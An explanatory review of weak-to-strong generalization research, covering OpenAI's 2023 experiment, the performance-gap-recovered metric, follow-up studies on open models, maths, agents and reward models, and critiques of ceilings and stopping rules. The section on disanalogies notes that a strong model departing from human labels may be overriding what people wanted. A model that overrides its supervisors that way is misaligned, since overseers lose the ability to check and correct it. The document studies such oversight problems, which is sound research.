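# Weak-to-strong generalization: which reported gains held up in follow-up tests

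## The original experiment and its reported gains

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable language model, trained on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied the answers. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect and reported it in December 2023. They studied it because they expected that people would later have to supervise AI models whose work they could not check.

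Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

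The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the team later collapsed and that Leike now heads alignment science at the rival developer Anthropic. In September 2026, Singh reported in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no lab has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough.

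Much research on the problem tries to strengthen the human judge. Proposals for scalable oversight include giving people help from models, such as a model that criticises another model's output, and breaking tasks into pieces small enough to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that better-trained judges and better review tools will probably not be enough without such protocols, because human judgement is itself limited. Burns and colleagues instead took flawed supervision as given and tested whether the trained model could generalise past the flaws.

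### A weak model in place of the human

In 2023, researchers could not directly test how well humans can supervise superhuman models. No broadly superhuman models existed, and a task that no person can evaluate has no answer key for scoring the results. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can measure how well this works. The setup is also easy to run, since it needs no human participants and works with any pair of models and any task that has known answers.

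There is good reason to expect no gain from training a large model on a weaker model's labels, because training pushes the large model to reproduce those labels, errors included. With unlimited data, a large model that fitted the labels perfectly would give the same answers as its supervisor and be no more accurate.

The case for optimism rests on pretraining, the initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code plausibly already has some internal representation of whether a piece of code follows an instruction. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task is wanted, not teach it, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

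EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the experiment on open models, combined the two arguments. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, since those habits produced them. But a pretrained model may start out much more disposed towards the truth than towards those habits, and it can then discount the labels as a Bayesian reasoner with a strong prior discounts contrary data. On this view, the student beats its supervisor only if training does not push it too close to a perfect fit with the weak labels, so a lower training loss can mean a worse student.

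### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment consists of three finetuning runs, finetuning being further training of a pretrained model on one narrow task.

1. The researchers finetune a small pretrained model on correct labels, the ground truth. This gives the *weak supervisor*. They then collect its predictions on examples it has not seen, and these predictions are the *weak labels*.
2. They finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This gives the *strong student*.
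3. They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This gives the *strong ceiling*, which is meant to represent what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half. Without the split, the supervisor would label examples it had already trained on, and its labels would be more accurate than those it could produce for new examples.

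Weak labels can be soft or hard. A soft label is the probability the supervisor assigns to an answer being correct. If the supervisor assigns 70%, the student trains towards 0.7. A hard label keeps only the supervisor's top choice, in this case "correct". An uncertain guess therefore affects the student less than a confident one when the labels are soft, but equally when they are hard.

To compare results across tasks and models, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

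PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the student had scored 57%, below its supervisor, its PGR would be −0.15.

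The ratio and the three runs have become standard in this literature, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes them as the pipeline that subsequent work adopted. But PGR doesn't show how large the gap is, and the smaller the gap, the more a measurement error changes PGR. In the example, a one-point error in measuring the student moves PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were only 64%, leaving a four-point gap, the same error would move it by 0.25. PGR also depends on how well the researchers trained the ceiling. If that run had reached only 76%, PGR would have been 0.75 with the same student.

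### The models and the tasks

All the main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. The largest was GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, which used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In the paper, "GPT-2-level" means comparable to GPT-2 in ability. The models in the series share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and do not include OpenAI's released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

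The first group of tasks consisted of 22 public natural language processing (NLP) datasets, covering areas including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and inference. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into a two-way classification problem. For example, a multiple-choice question became a set of question-and-answer pairs for the model to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers balanced the two classes so that random guessing would score 50%.

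The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model was given the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. This was the only main task in which a model generated its answer instead of choosing between two classes. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student on another 50,000, and the test set held 5,000. The models' pretraining data already included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, but the moves played in those games are often not the best ones.

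The remaining setting, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train assistants. A reward model scores responses, and developers then train an assistant to produce responses that score highly. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own ChatGPT preference data, in which people had picked the better of two responses to the same conversation. The model scores each response separately, and a standard function converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one over the other. In the weak-to-strong version, the student learns from the small model's probabilities instead of the human choices. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward model agreed with people. They did not train an assistant against it, so the experiment does not show whether the scores would still match people's preferences once an assistant was optimising for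 them.

The training recipes differed between settings in ways that become relevant when others try to repeat the results.

| Setting | What the model predicts | Weak labels | Passes through the data | Stops early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 NLP datasets | Which of two classes is correct | Soft | 2 | Yes, judged against weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Hard | 5 | No |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two responses people preferred | Soft | 1 | No |

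### What plain finetuning recovered

In the baseline method, which Burns and colleagues called naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with an ordinary loss and no further technique. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but by widely varying margins.

The gains were largest on the NLP tasks. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap, which is the figure people usually quote. In the hardest case, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the 22 datasets was about 25%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

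The chess results were mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. The trend with student size was reversed, with larger students recovering a smaller share of the performance gap for a given supervisor.

On the ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, the student almost never recovered more than 20%.

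The direction of these trends arguably matters more than any single percentage, because the research is motivated by cases where the gap between supervisor and student is very large. Extrapolating from the NLP tasks suggests that stronger students make better use of weak supervision, while extrapolating from chess suggests the opposite. The reward-modelling result is not reassuring under either extrapolation, because it is the weakest result and comes from the only task that is an actual step in RLHF. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the NLP and reward-modelling results among their unanswered questions.

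Burns and colleagues found it encouraging that the baseline showed the effect at all, but they also took the results as evidence against relying on RLHF as it stands. The 2023 paper lists among its main findings that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), changed this to "may scale poorly". The headline numbers stayed the same, so the new wording reflects less confidence in what they imply.

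Burns and colleagues also tested ways to improve on the baseline. They added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median PGR on NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Generative finetuning, an extra round of ordinary text prediction on the preference data, gave a smaller improvement in reward modelling.

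For chess, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used bootstrapping, an older idea in alignment research. Instead of having the smallest model supervise the largest directly, it inserted two models of intermediate size, and each model labelled fresh data to train the next larger one. This suited chess because students there recovered a good share of small performance gaps but very little of large ones. Bootstrapping improved performance gap recovered (PGR) in chess, most of all for the larger students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on the NLP tasks and did not help with reward modelling, where PGR had not been falling as the gap widened.

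Burns and colleagues acknowledged that no method worked in all three settings. They presented the techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. While developing the methods, they checked results against ground truth many times, which a supervisor of a superhuman model could not do. These checks also created a risk of tuning the methods to the test. To limit that risk, the researchers kept GPT-4 and about half of the NLP datasets out of the development work.

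### Two disanalogies

Even a perfect score in this experiment would not settle whether the results apply to people supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues identified two differences between that situation and their setup, both of which could make the results look better than they should.

*Imitation saliency* is how easily a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they train on human text as current models do. If finetuned on human labels, such a model might learn to predict the rater's answers, including the mistakes, even when it could give better ones. GPT-4 was not similarly prepared to imitate a small language model. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. Part of the reported gain may therefore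 arise because small models are harder to imitate than human supervisors would be.

*Pretraining leakage*, in which the student has already seen human-level performance on similar tasks in its pretraining data, may have made its abilities artificially easy to elicit. People have written at length about many of the things the NLP datasets test. SciQ, for example, consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained similar questions with good answers. Future models won't have superhuman answers written by people in their pretraining data. If they acquire superhuman abilities in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning, those abilities may be harder to elicit with weak labels. Burns and colleagues offered one small image-classification experiment as evidence that weak-to-strong generalization does not depend on leakage, and called for more systematic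 work.

The experiment also uses an answer key to determine who is right when student and supervisor disagree, and no such key exists when the supervisors are people. A model that departs from a human label may be correcting a mistake or overriding something the person really wanted, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. EleutherAI concluded that even when a model happens to generalise in the desired way, someone has to verify this using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

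### Which parts later researchers changed

OpenAI wanted others to take up the experiment, and its public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), came with open-source code and a $10 million grant programme for research on superhuman alignment. However, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because the GPT-4 base models and the ChatGPT preference data are proprietary. Nor can they compare results dataset by dataset, because the paper's charts replace the names of the NLP datasets with numbers in random order. The released code also departs from the paper's exact settings, as OpenAI acknowledged in its README, *Weak-to-strong generalization*. Follow-up work has therefore tested whether the design gives similar results with other models and data.

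EleutherAI kept the original NLP datasets but changed the models, using an open model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. It also replaced accuracy with a measure of how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Other studies changed the data. In the original experiment, the data for the supervisor, the student and the test all came from the same source, whereas *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses data that differ. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student ended up worse than its supervisor, which Burns and colleagues had rarely seen. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies a similar test to reward models, where the shift is in the preferences.

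Both theorists and experimenters have studied the supervisor's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to misfit, the measured disagreement between the trained student and its supervisor, under stated mathematical conditions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* changes which of the weak labels the student trains on. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) replaces labels with the weak model's critiques of the strong model's work, on the grounds that a useful criticism may be easier to produce than a correct verdict.

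Burns and colleagues used finished base models as students, so each student's pretraining was fixed. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) varies it by starting from hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how Anthropic automated the search for better training methods with nine instances of its Claude model, then tried the best result on a production system.

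## Repeating the experiment on other tasks and open models

The original gains came from proprietary models, mostly on tasks where the model only had to choose between two classes. In 2024 EleutherAI ran the same tasks on open models, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. Unlike the models in OpenAI's series, these two have different developers and pretraining datasets.

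The student has 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor. EleutherAI assumes that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, which would make the compute gap about 250-fold, far smaller than the widest gap in the original experiment. The replication therefore tests a moderately weak supervisor, and its result can't be extrapolated to a very weak one.

EleutherAI used the 22 original NLP datasets, included SciQ both with and without its supporting passages, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. It finetuned for three passes over the data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. It decided when to stop training the student by checking it against weak labels on a separate validation set, without using the correct answers.

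The metric was ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a high AUC even if its cut-off between the two classes is wrong, so a performance gap recovered (PGR) based on AUC is not directly comparable with one based on accuracy.

On four datasets (three on ethics and OpenBookQA, which tests science), the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all the other 21 datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect on classification tasks does not depend on GPT-4.

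However, EleutherAI's default in these runs was a version of the auxiliary confidence loss, in which half of the training target comes from the student's own current prediction. The difference between this loss and the ordinary one was small and not statistically significant, so naive finetuning probably also beats the supervisor on most of these datasets, but EleutherAI got the 21 out of 21 result with the modified loss.

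### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

In chess, where the model had to produce a move, plain finetuning had already fallen short when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues got their best results there by bootstrapping.

Mathematical reasoning requires a much longer answer than a chess move. The usual datasets are GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The model writes out a solution, and researchers check the final answer.

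In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had three small models supervise Llama 2 70B on GSM8K and MATH. As in the original experiment, each supervisor trained on one half of the data and labelled the other, here by writing out full solutions. The split was random, with 7,000 problems in each half for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. The naively finetuned student trained on all the supervisor's solutions, right or wrong.

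Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, gave the same second-half questions to newer models. Their supervisors were the released chat models Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and their students were base models from the same families, with 70 billion and 67 billion parameters.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for naive finetuning. Some of the weak and ceiling scores are calculated from the accuracies and PGRs in the two papers.

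| Study | Supervisor | Task | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | GSM8K | 25.2 | 29.0 | 72 | 0.08 |
| | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 33.8 | 42.4 | 72 | 0.22 |
| | Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 59.5 | 61.3 | 72 | 0.15 |
| | Gemma 2B | MATH | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.8 | −0.26 |
| | Llama 2 7B | MATH | 4.4 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 0.10 |
| | Mistral 7B | MATH | 13.6 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 0.19 |
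| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 0.07 |
| | DeepSeek 7B Chat | GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 0.51 |
| | DeepSeek 7B Chat | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 0.66 |

Shi and colleagues also ran Llama 3 on MATH, but the accuracy and PGR they report for that baseline are inconsistent with each other, so the table omits it.

The student beat its supervisor in eight of these nine cases, although often by very little. Yang and colleagues cite the ninth, Gemma on MATH, to argue that naive finetuning is inadequate for hard reasoning, but it is weak evidence. The student fell short by eight questions out of 500, and chance alone can easily move a score near 10% by more than a point. The PGR of −0.26 looks dramatic mainly because the whole gap is only 6.2 points.

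Yang and colleagues' comparison with prompting is much stronger evidence. They put four of Gemma's GSM8K solutions in Llama 2 70B's prompt as examples, without training the model or checking whether the solutions were correct. It solved 56.5% of the test problems this way, compared with 29.0% after finetuning on all 7,000 of Gemma's solutions. The large model could evidently solve many more of the problems than its finetuned version did, and naive finetuning had taught it to answer more like Gemma.

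The supervisor's wrong solutions account for much of the loss. When Yang and colleagues used the answer key to remove them, the student reached 46.4%. They also tried filtering without the key, keeping a problem only if Gemma's answer matched the one the large model gave when prompted with examples. Training on Gemma's solutions to those problems gave 42.9%, nearly as good as filtering with the key.

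Adding the large model's own solutions and repeating the process raised the best score to 60.1%. Yang and colleagues then added preference training, in which the student learns to favour one solution over another. They chose the favoured solution by how often its final answer appeared across ten attempts by the student. This brought the Gemma-supervised student to 64.5% on GSM8K, short of the ceiling of about 72%. On MATH, the same method lowered accuracy with all three supervisors, while a variant raised it by one to two points.

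Yang and colleagues also tried a harder test, OlympicArena, which collects olympiad-level problems from several subjects. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B. The training questions came without solutions, so the student could not be trained on correct solutions to measure a ceiling. The supervisor scored 11.8% on the 313 test questions, and the naively finetuned student scored 12.5%, a gain of two questions. Their full method reached 15.7%, or ten more questions than naive finetuning.

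The DeepSeek students recovered more than half of the gap on the same two datasets where Llama 2 70B never recovered more than 22%, so mathematical reasoning as such can't explain the small gain. Yang and colleagues used LoRA with batches of 8 examples, while Shi and colleagues trained all the weights with batches of 128 and a lower learning rate. Perhaps the Llama 2 students fitted the weak solutions more closely, but neither group tested this. Llama 3 also recovered very little under Shi and colleagues' training recipe, which suggests that the recipe is not the whole explanation.

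The supervisors differed too. A released chat model has been trained to follow instructions and explain its work, while a base model has not. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) defines its weak teacher as a small or inaccurate model that has already been trained in long step-by-step reasoning, and its student as a model with more capacity but no such training. In setups like these, the weaker supervisor has training that the student lacks, so part of the student's gain may come from picking up a way of working that the supervisor already has.

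### Training several skills together

The experiments so far trained a separate student for each task, but a developer would normally want one model with many skills. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained a single student on eight datasets at once, covering mathematics, planning, fact-checking, science questions and several kinds of everyday reasoning. The models were from the Qwen1.5 series. In the basic setup, the 0.5B model supervised the 1.8B model, the 1.8B supervised the 4B, and the 4B supervised the 7B.

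On average across the eight datasets, naively finetuned students beat their supervisors at every step. One student trained on all eight datasets did about as well as separate students trained on one dataset each. With the 0.5B supervisor, naive finetuning recovered about 30% of the gap to the ceiling. This PGR is higher than most of those for mathematics alone, but lower than the roughly 50% typical of the original NLP results.

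Zhou and colleagues also tested whether poor supervision of one skill damages the others. They replaced the weak answers for some skills with answers from an even smaller model, and the student's performance on the remaining skills hardly changed. Removing some skills from training didn't hurt the rest either. Reassuringly, errors in one area don't seem to spread to others. It also means that good supervision in one area probably can't compensate for bad supervision in another. An average over eight skills could therefore hide one on which the student gained nothing.

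To improve on naive finetuning, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to select which weak answers to keep. Its positive examples were answers on which the supervisor and the trained student agreed, and its negative examples were the student's answers where they disagreed. The final student trained first on all the weak answers and then on the selected ones. With the 0.5B supervisor, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%. The advantage largely disappeared when the 4B model, whose answers were mostly correct already, supervised the 7B model. In another test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the method still recovered more than 30% of the gap.

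Zhou and colleagues also had the trained student relabel the data and trained a second copy of the model on those labels, which made performance worse. Chess bootstrapping also trains models on newly generated labels, but each set of labels goes to a larger model. Since relabelling failed when model size stayed fixed, the extra capacity at each step seems to matter, although Zhou and colleagues did not test chess.

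### Agents that learn from a weak model's attempts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, used tasks that take many actions rather than a single answer. In simulation, the model searches a shop for a product that meets a request (WebShop), carries out simple experiments (ScienceWorld), and does household chores (AlfWorld). In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 2 13B.

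The supervisor first trained on expert demonstrations and then attempted each training task several times. Ye and colleagues combined attempts that began with the same actions into a tree that branches wherever the supervisor acted differently. One version of the student learned to prefer the better-scoring branch wherever two attempts diverged. The other version learned to imitate the best path through the tree, which the researchers found with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that searches more in branches that have scored well so far.

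The average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, branch preferences | Student, tree search | Strong model, expert demonstrations | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.1 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.2 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| AlfWorld | 44.8 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 59.0 |

The column for expert demonstrations is the closest match to the strong ceiling in the original experiment. The ceiling model in the last column also had preference training, which taught it to favour the experts' attempts over its own. Against this higher ceiling, the tree-search student has a PGR of about 0.88 on WebShop, 1.08 on ScienceWorld and 0.89 on AlfWorld.

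The simulated environment scored every attempt, and those scores determined which branches the student learned to prefer. The student therefore had reliable information about success that the weak model did not supply, and that people would lack if they couldn't tell whether a superhuman model had done a task properly. These would be the best results in this section if the supervision had been purely weak, as Ye and colleagues describe it.

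A closer comparison is with a strong model that trained on expert demonstrations and then learned from preferences between its own attempts, scored by the same environment. This model got 52.0 on WebShop, 54.9 on ScienceWorld and 53.7 on AlfWorld. The student that learned from the weak model's branches scored 1.2, 0.5 and 2.3 points higher. The weak model's attempts therefore seem useful for training, but these differences are much smaller than the gains over the weak supervisor. The results include no student that simply imitated all the weak attempts, so they don't show whether naive finetuning works for agents.

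### Random splits and easy-to-hard splits

The original experiment and the mathematics study by Yang and colleagues split their training data without regard to difficulty. The supervisor therefore learns from problems about as hard as those it will label, and its mistakes are spread throughout the student's training data. Human supervisors would probably have reliable labels for easy problems but none for hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this version of the problem easy-to-hard generalization.

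With a random split, the student has to avoid copying errors, while with an easy-to-hard split it has to extend what it learned from correct examples to problems unlike them. Yang and colleagues treat easy-to-hard training as a separate category because it requires correct answers, which their own student never sees.

Filtering out unreliable labels partly turns the first problem into the second. Shi and colleagues had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept the question only if the most common answer appeared often enough. This raised the Llama 3 student's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% with naive finetuning to 80.3%, almost exactly the ceiling, and the DeepSeek student's from 62.4% to 71.1%.

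A stricter threshold made the remaining labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse. The remaining questions were easier, with average difficulty on a five-level scale falling from 3.48 to 2.66. They were also less varied. Counting and probability problems, for instance, fell from 10.8% of the set to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues blame the student's decline on this loss of hard and varied questions. A stricter threshold also leaves fewer training examples, which could explain some of the decline.

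They then had the student from the first round answer the discarded hard questions, and added back those it answered consistently. Llama 3 rose further to 81.5% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek to 72.9%. When they added back all the discarded questions without checking for consistency, the Llama 3 student did no better than before, and at most thresholds it did slightly worse. Hard questions seem to help only if their answers are reasonably reliable. The best threshold also varied between tasks, and Shi and colleagues have no automatic way to choose it, so a supervisor without an answer key could easily filter too much or too little.

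Yang and colleagues split MATH randomly and reported results by difficulty. Llama 2 7B solved about 7% of the easiest problems, and the student it supervised solved more than 30% of them after training with the improved method. On the two hardest levels, the student did better than the ceiling. That is encouraging for hard problems, but the supervisor had trained on correct solutions at every level and had attempted hard problems for the student to learn from, neither of which would happen under a true easy-to-hard split.

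### Which tasks show large gains

In these studies, gains were most dependable on classification and least on free-form mathematics. One plausible reason is that a wrong solution to a maths problem trains the student on a whole sequence of wrong targets, while a wrong label on a two-way question gives it only one. Solutions with correct final answers can also contain bad steps. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, 88% of the Gemma solutions to GSM8K that passed the first filter had the right final answer, but when the researchers checked a sample of them, only 73% had no errors in the steps.

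On GSM8K, more accurate supervisors produced more accurate students. Students scored 29.0% with Gemma as the supervisor, 42.4% with Llama 2 7B and 61.3% with Mistral. PGR did not follow the same order, as it was highest with Llama 2 7B. Yang and colleagues found so little meaning in how PGR varied between supervisors that they reported accuracy in their main results instead.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that the gain depends on how many training examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can learn. This could explain why similar tasks give such different gains. For example, a film review might contain the word "terrible" and also a sarcastic sentence. A weak model that recognises only the word will label the review correctly, and a strong student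 can learn from that label what sarcasm looks like. The student can then classify a sarcastic review that contains no obvious negative word, which the weak model can't do.

On this account, adding these overlapping examples should barely improve the supervisor but greatly improve the student, and Shin and colleagues give a theoretical result that supports this. The account also suggests that an easy-to-hard split should fail if the problems people can label have nothing in common with the ones they can't, because the student then has no correctly labelled examples from which to learn the hard patterns. A developer would therefore want to know how much the two kinds of problem overlap before relying on the method. Shin and colleagues offer an algorithm that estimates this overlap for different sources of data, so that a developer with a limited budget can choose the sources with the most.

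## Ceilings, stopping rules and stronger baselines

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from three measured scores, only one of which is the student's. It rises if the ceiling model is poorly trained or if the student's training happens to stop at a favorable point. PGR also does not account for how well the strong model performs without weak labels, which on some tasks is better than it performs with them.

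### Small gaps

When the supervisor and the ceiling are only one point apart, a one-point error in the student's score can change a PGR of 0.5 to 1.5 or −0.5, so the same student could appear to beat the ceiling or do worse than its supervisor.

Errors in the weak and ceiling scores also affect PGR, by amounts that depend on PGR itself. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 1/gap, where the gap is the ceiling score minus the weak score. When one point is small compared with the gap, a one-point error in the ceiling score changes PGR by about PGR/gap, and one in the weak score changes it by about (1 − PGR)/gap. An error in the ceiling score therefore has little effect when PGR is near 0, but almost as much effect as an equal error in the student's score when PGR is near 1.

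*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which trains reward models on weak preference labels, reports an extreme PGR of 1537.5%, or about 15.4. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between safer and less safe responses. The student, trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, scored 89.20%, 1.23 points more than its supervisor. The ceiling scored only 0.08 points more than the supervisor, a difference of about one pair in a test set of 1,222.

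The standard deviation across random seeds was 0.48 points for the supervisor's score and 0.42 for the ceiling's, so the experiment can't establish which of the two was better. If the ceiling had scored 0.42 points higher, PGR would have been about 2.5. With a ceiling 0.42 points lower, it would have been −3.6, even though the student would have beaten both other models.

Some naive finetuning results from the same study show that PGR can be a poor measure of the size of the gain. The scores are percentages, and the PGRs are calculated from them.

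| Model family and dataset | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 1.71 | 0.32 |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92 | 90.83 | 89.28 | 4.91 | 1.46 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | 0.82 | 10.25 |

The student in the last row gained half as much as the one in the first row, but its PGR is about 30 times as high. That one value also distorts the mean. Across the study's twelve combinations of model family and dataset, naive finetuning has a mean PGR of 1.41, which drops to 0.61 without the last row. The median drops only from 0.86 to 0.73, which is a good reason to use medians, as Burns and colleagues did on their NLP tasks. The 2026 study notes that PGR can take extreme values, reports it mainly for comparison with earlier work, and adds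 the gain in points.

### Students that beat their ceiling

A PGR above 1 means a model did better with flawed labels than a copy of it with correct ones. Noise is enough to explain a tiny gap between the two, but it is a less convincing explanation for the Llama student on PKU-SafeRLHF, which finished 1.55 points above its ceiling, about twice the spread between seeds. Shi and colleagues' Llama 3 student also beat its ceiling on grade-school mathematics after filtering and relabelling, with a PGR of about 1.2.

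One possible cause of the high PGRs is a poorly trained ceiling. Training on correct labels may have stopped too soon, run too long, used an unsuitable learning rate or had too few examples. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used one training recipe across its methods, with three passes over the data and no search for the best settings for each, so some ceilings may well have been below the model's best. The labels could also matter, because a weak supervisor's soft labels record how sure it was, while human preferences record only a choice, and people often disagree about which response is better. The study did not try to separate these causes, so its high PGRs do not prove that its ceilings were too low.

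Burns and colleagues described the ceiling as representing everything the strong model knows, but in their own results it depended heavily on how the model was trained. On a subset of the NLP tasks, finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% average accuracy. Training only a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the frozen model's internal activations, gave 72%, also with correct labels. The same student would have a much higher PGR if the ceiling were 72%. On some NLP datasets, accuracy with correct labels even fell as the models grew. The larger models are unlikely to have known less about those tasks, so the ceiling there probably reflects the finetuning more than the knowledge.

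If better training widened the gap by a fifth, every PGR would fall by a sixth, for example from 0.80 to 0.67 or from 0.10 to 0.08. This would weaken a claim of near-complete recovery but barely change the poor result on ChatGPT preference data.

A change that improves the student can also raise the ceiling. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues added an extra round of text prediction, which helped both students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. A comparison with the old ceiling would have counted this general improvement as a weak-to-strong gain, so they gave the ceiling the same extra round. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

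### Stopping at the right moment

A student trained on weak labels may first learn the task and then learn its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this most clearly when the student was much larger than the supervisor. True accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen all the training data once. The student can learn the supervisor's errors from fresh examples because those errors follow patterns, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises examples it has seen repeatedly.

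On the NLP tasks, picking the point of highest true accuracy in each training run gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than the stopping rule actually used. That rule stopped training according to agreement with weak labels on held-out examples. On the ChatGPT preference data, picking the best point added about 5 percentage points.

The weak-label rule falls short because its validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. As the student starts to copy the supervisor's errors, it agrees with those labels more, so the validation score can keep rising while true accuracy falls. Only correct labels would show when accuracy starts to fall, and a person supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have them. Burns and colleagues selected the best point in training to estimate how much accuracy overfitting had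 cut, and they called this selection cheating. They also noted that picking the highest of several noisy measurements slightly overstates the result.

With both the extra round of text prediction and the best stopping point, PGR on the preference data reached roughly 30–40%, about the same as plain finetuning achieved on the other tasks. Part of that disappears without the forbidden labels used to choose the stopping point. The reward models probably contained more of the right information than their final scores suggest, but no one had a legitimate way to tell when to stop training.

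Later evidence on a usable stopping rule is mixed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested early stopping based on a validation set from the training distribution. With HelpSteer3 data, the Llama student's gain over its supervisor rose from 1.71 to 2.47 points, while the Qwen student went from 3.06 points below its supervisor to 3.84 points below. Both changes are about as large as the usual variation between seeds, so neither is strong evidence that the rule helps or hurts.

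The same objection applies to every other setting that researchers choose by true accuracy, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the threshold for discarding doubtful labels. If a researcher tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best true accuracy, the true labels have become part of the supervision.

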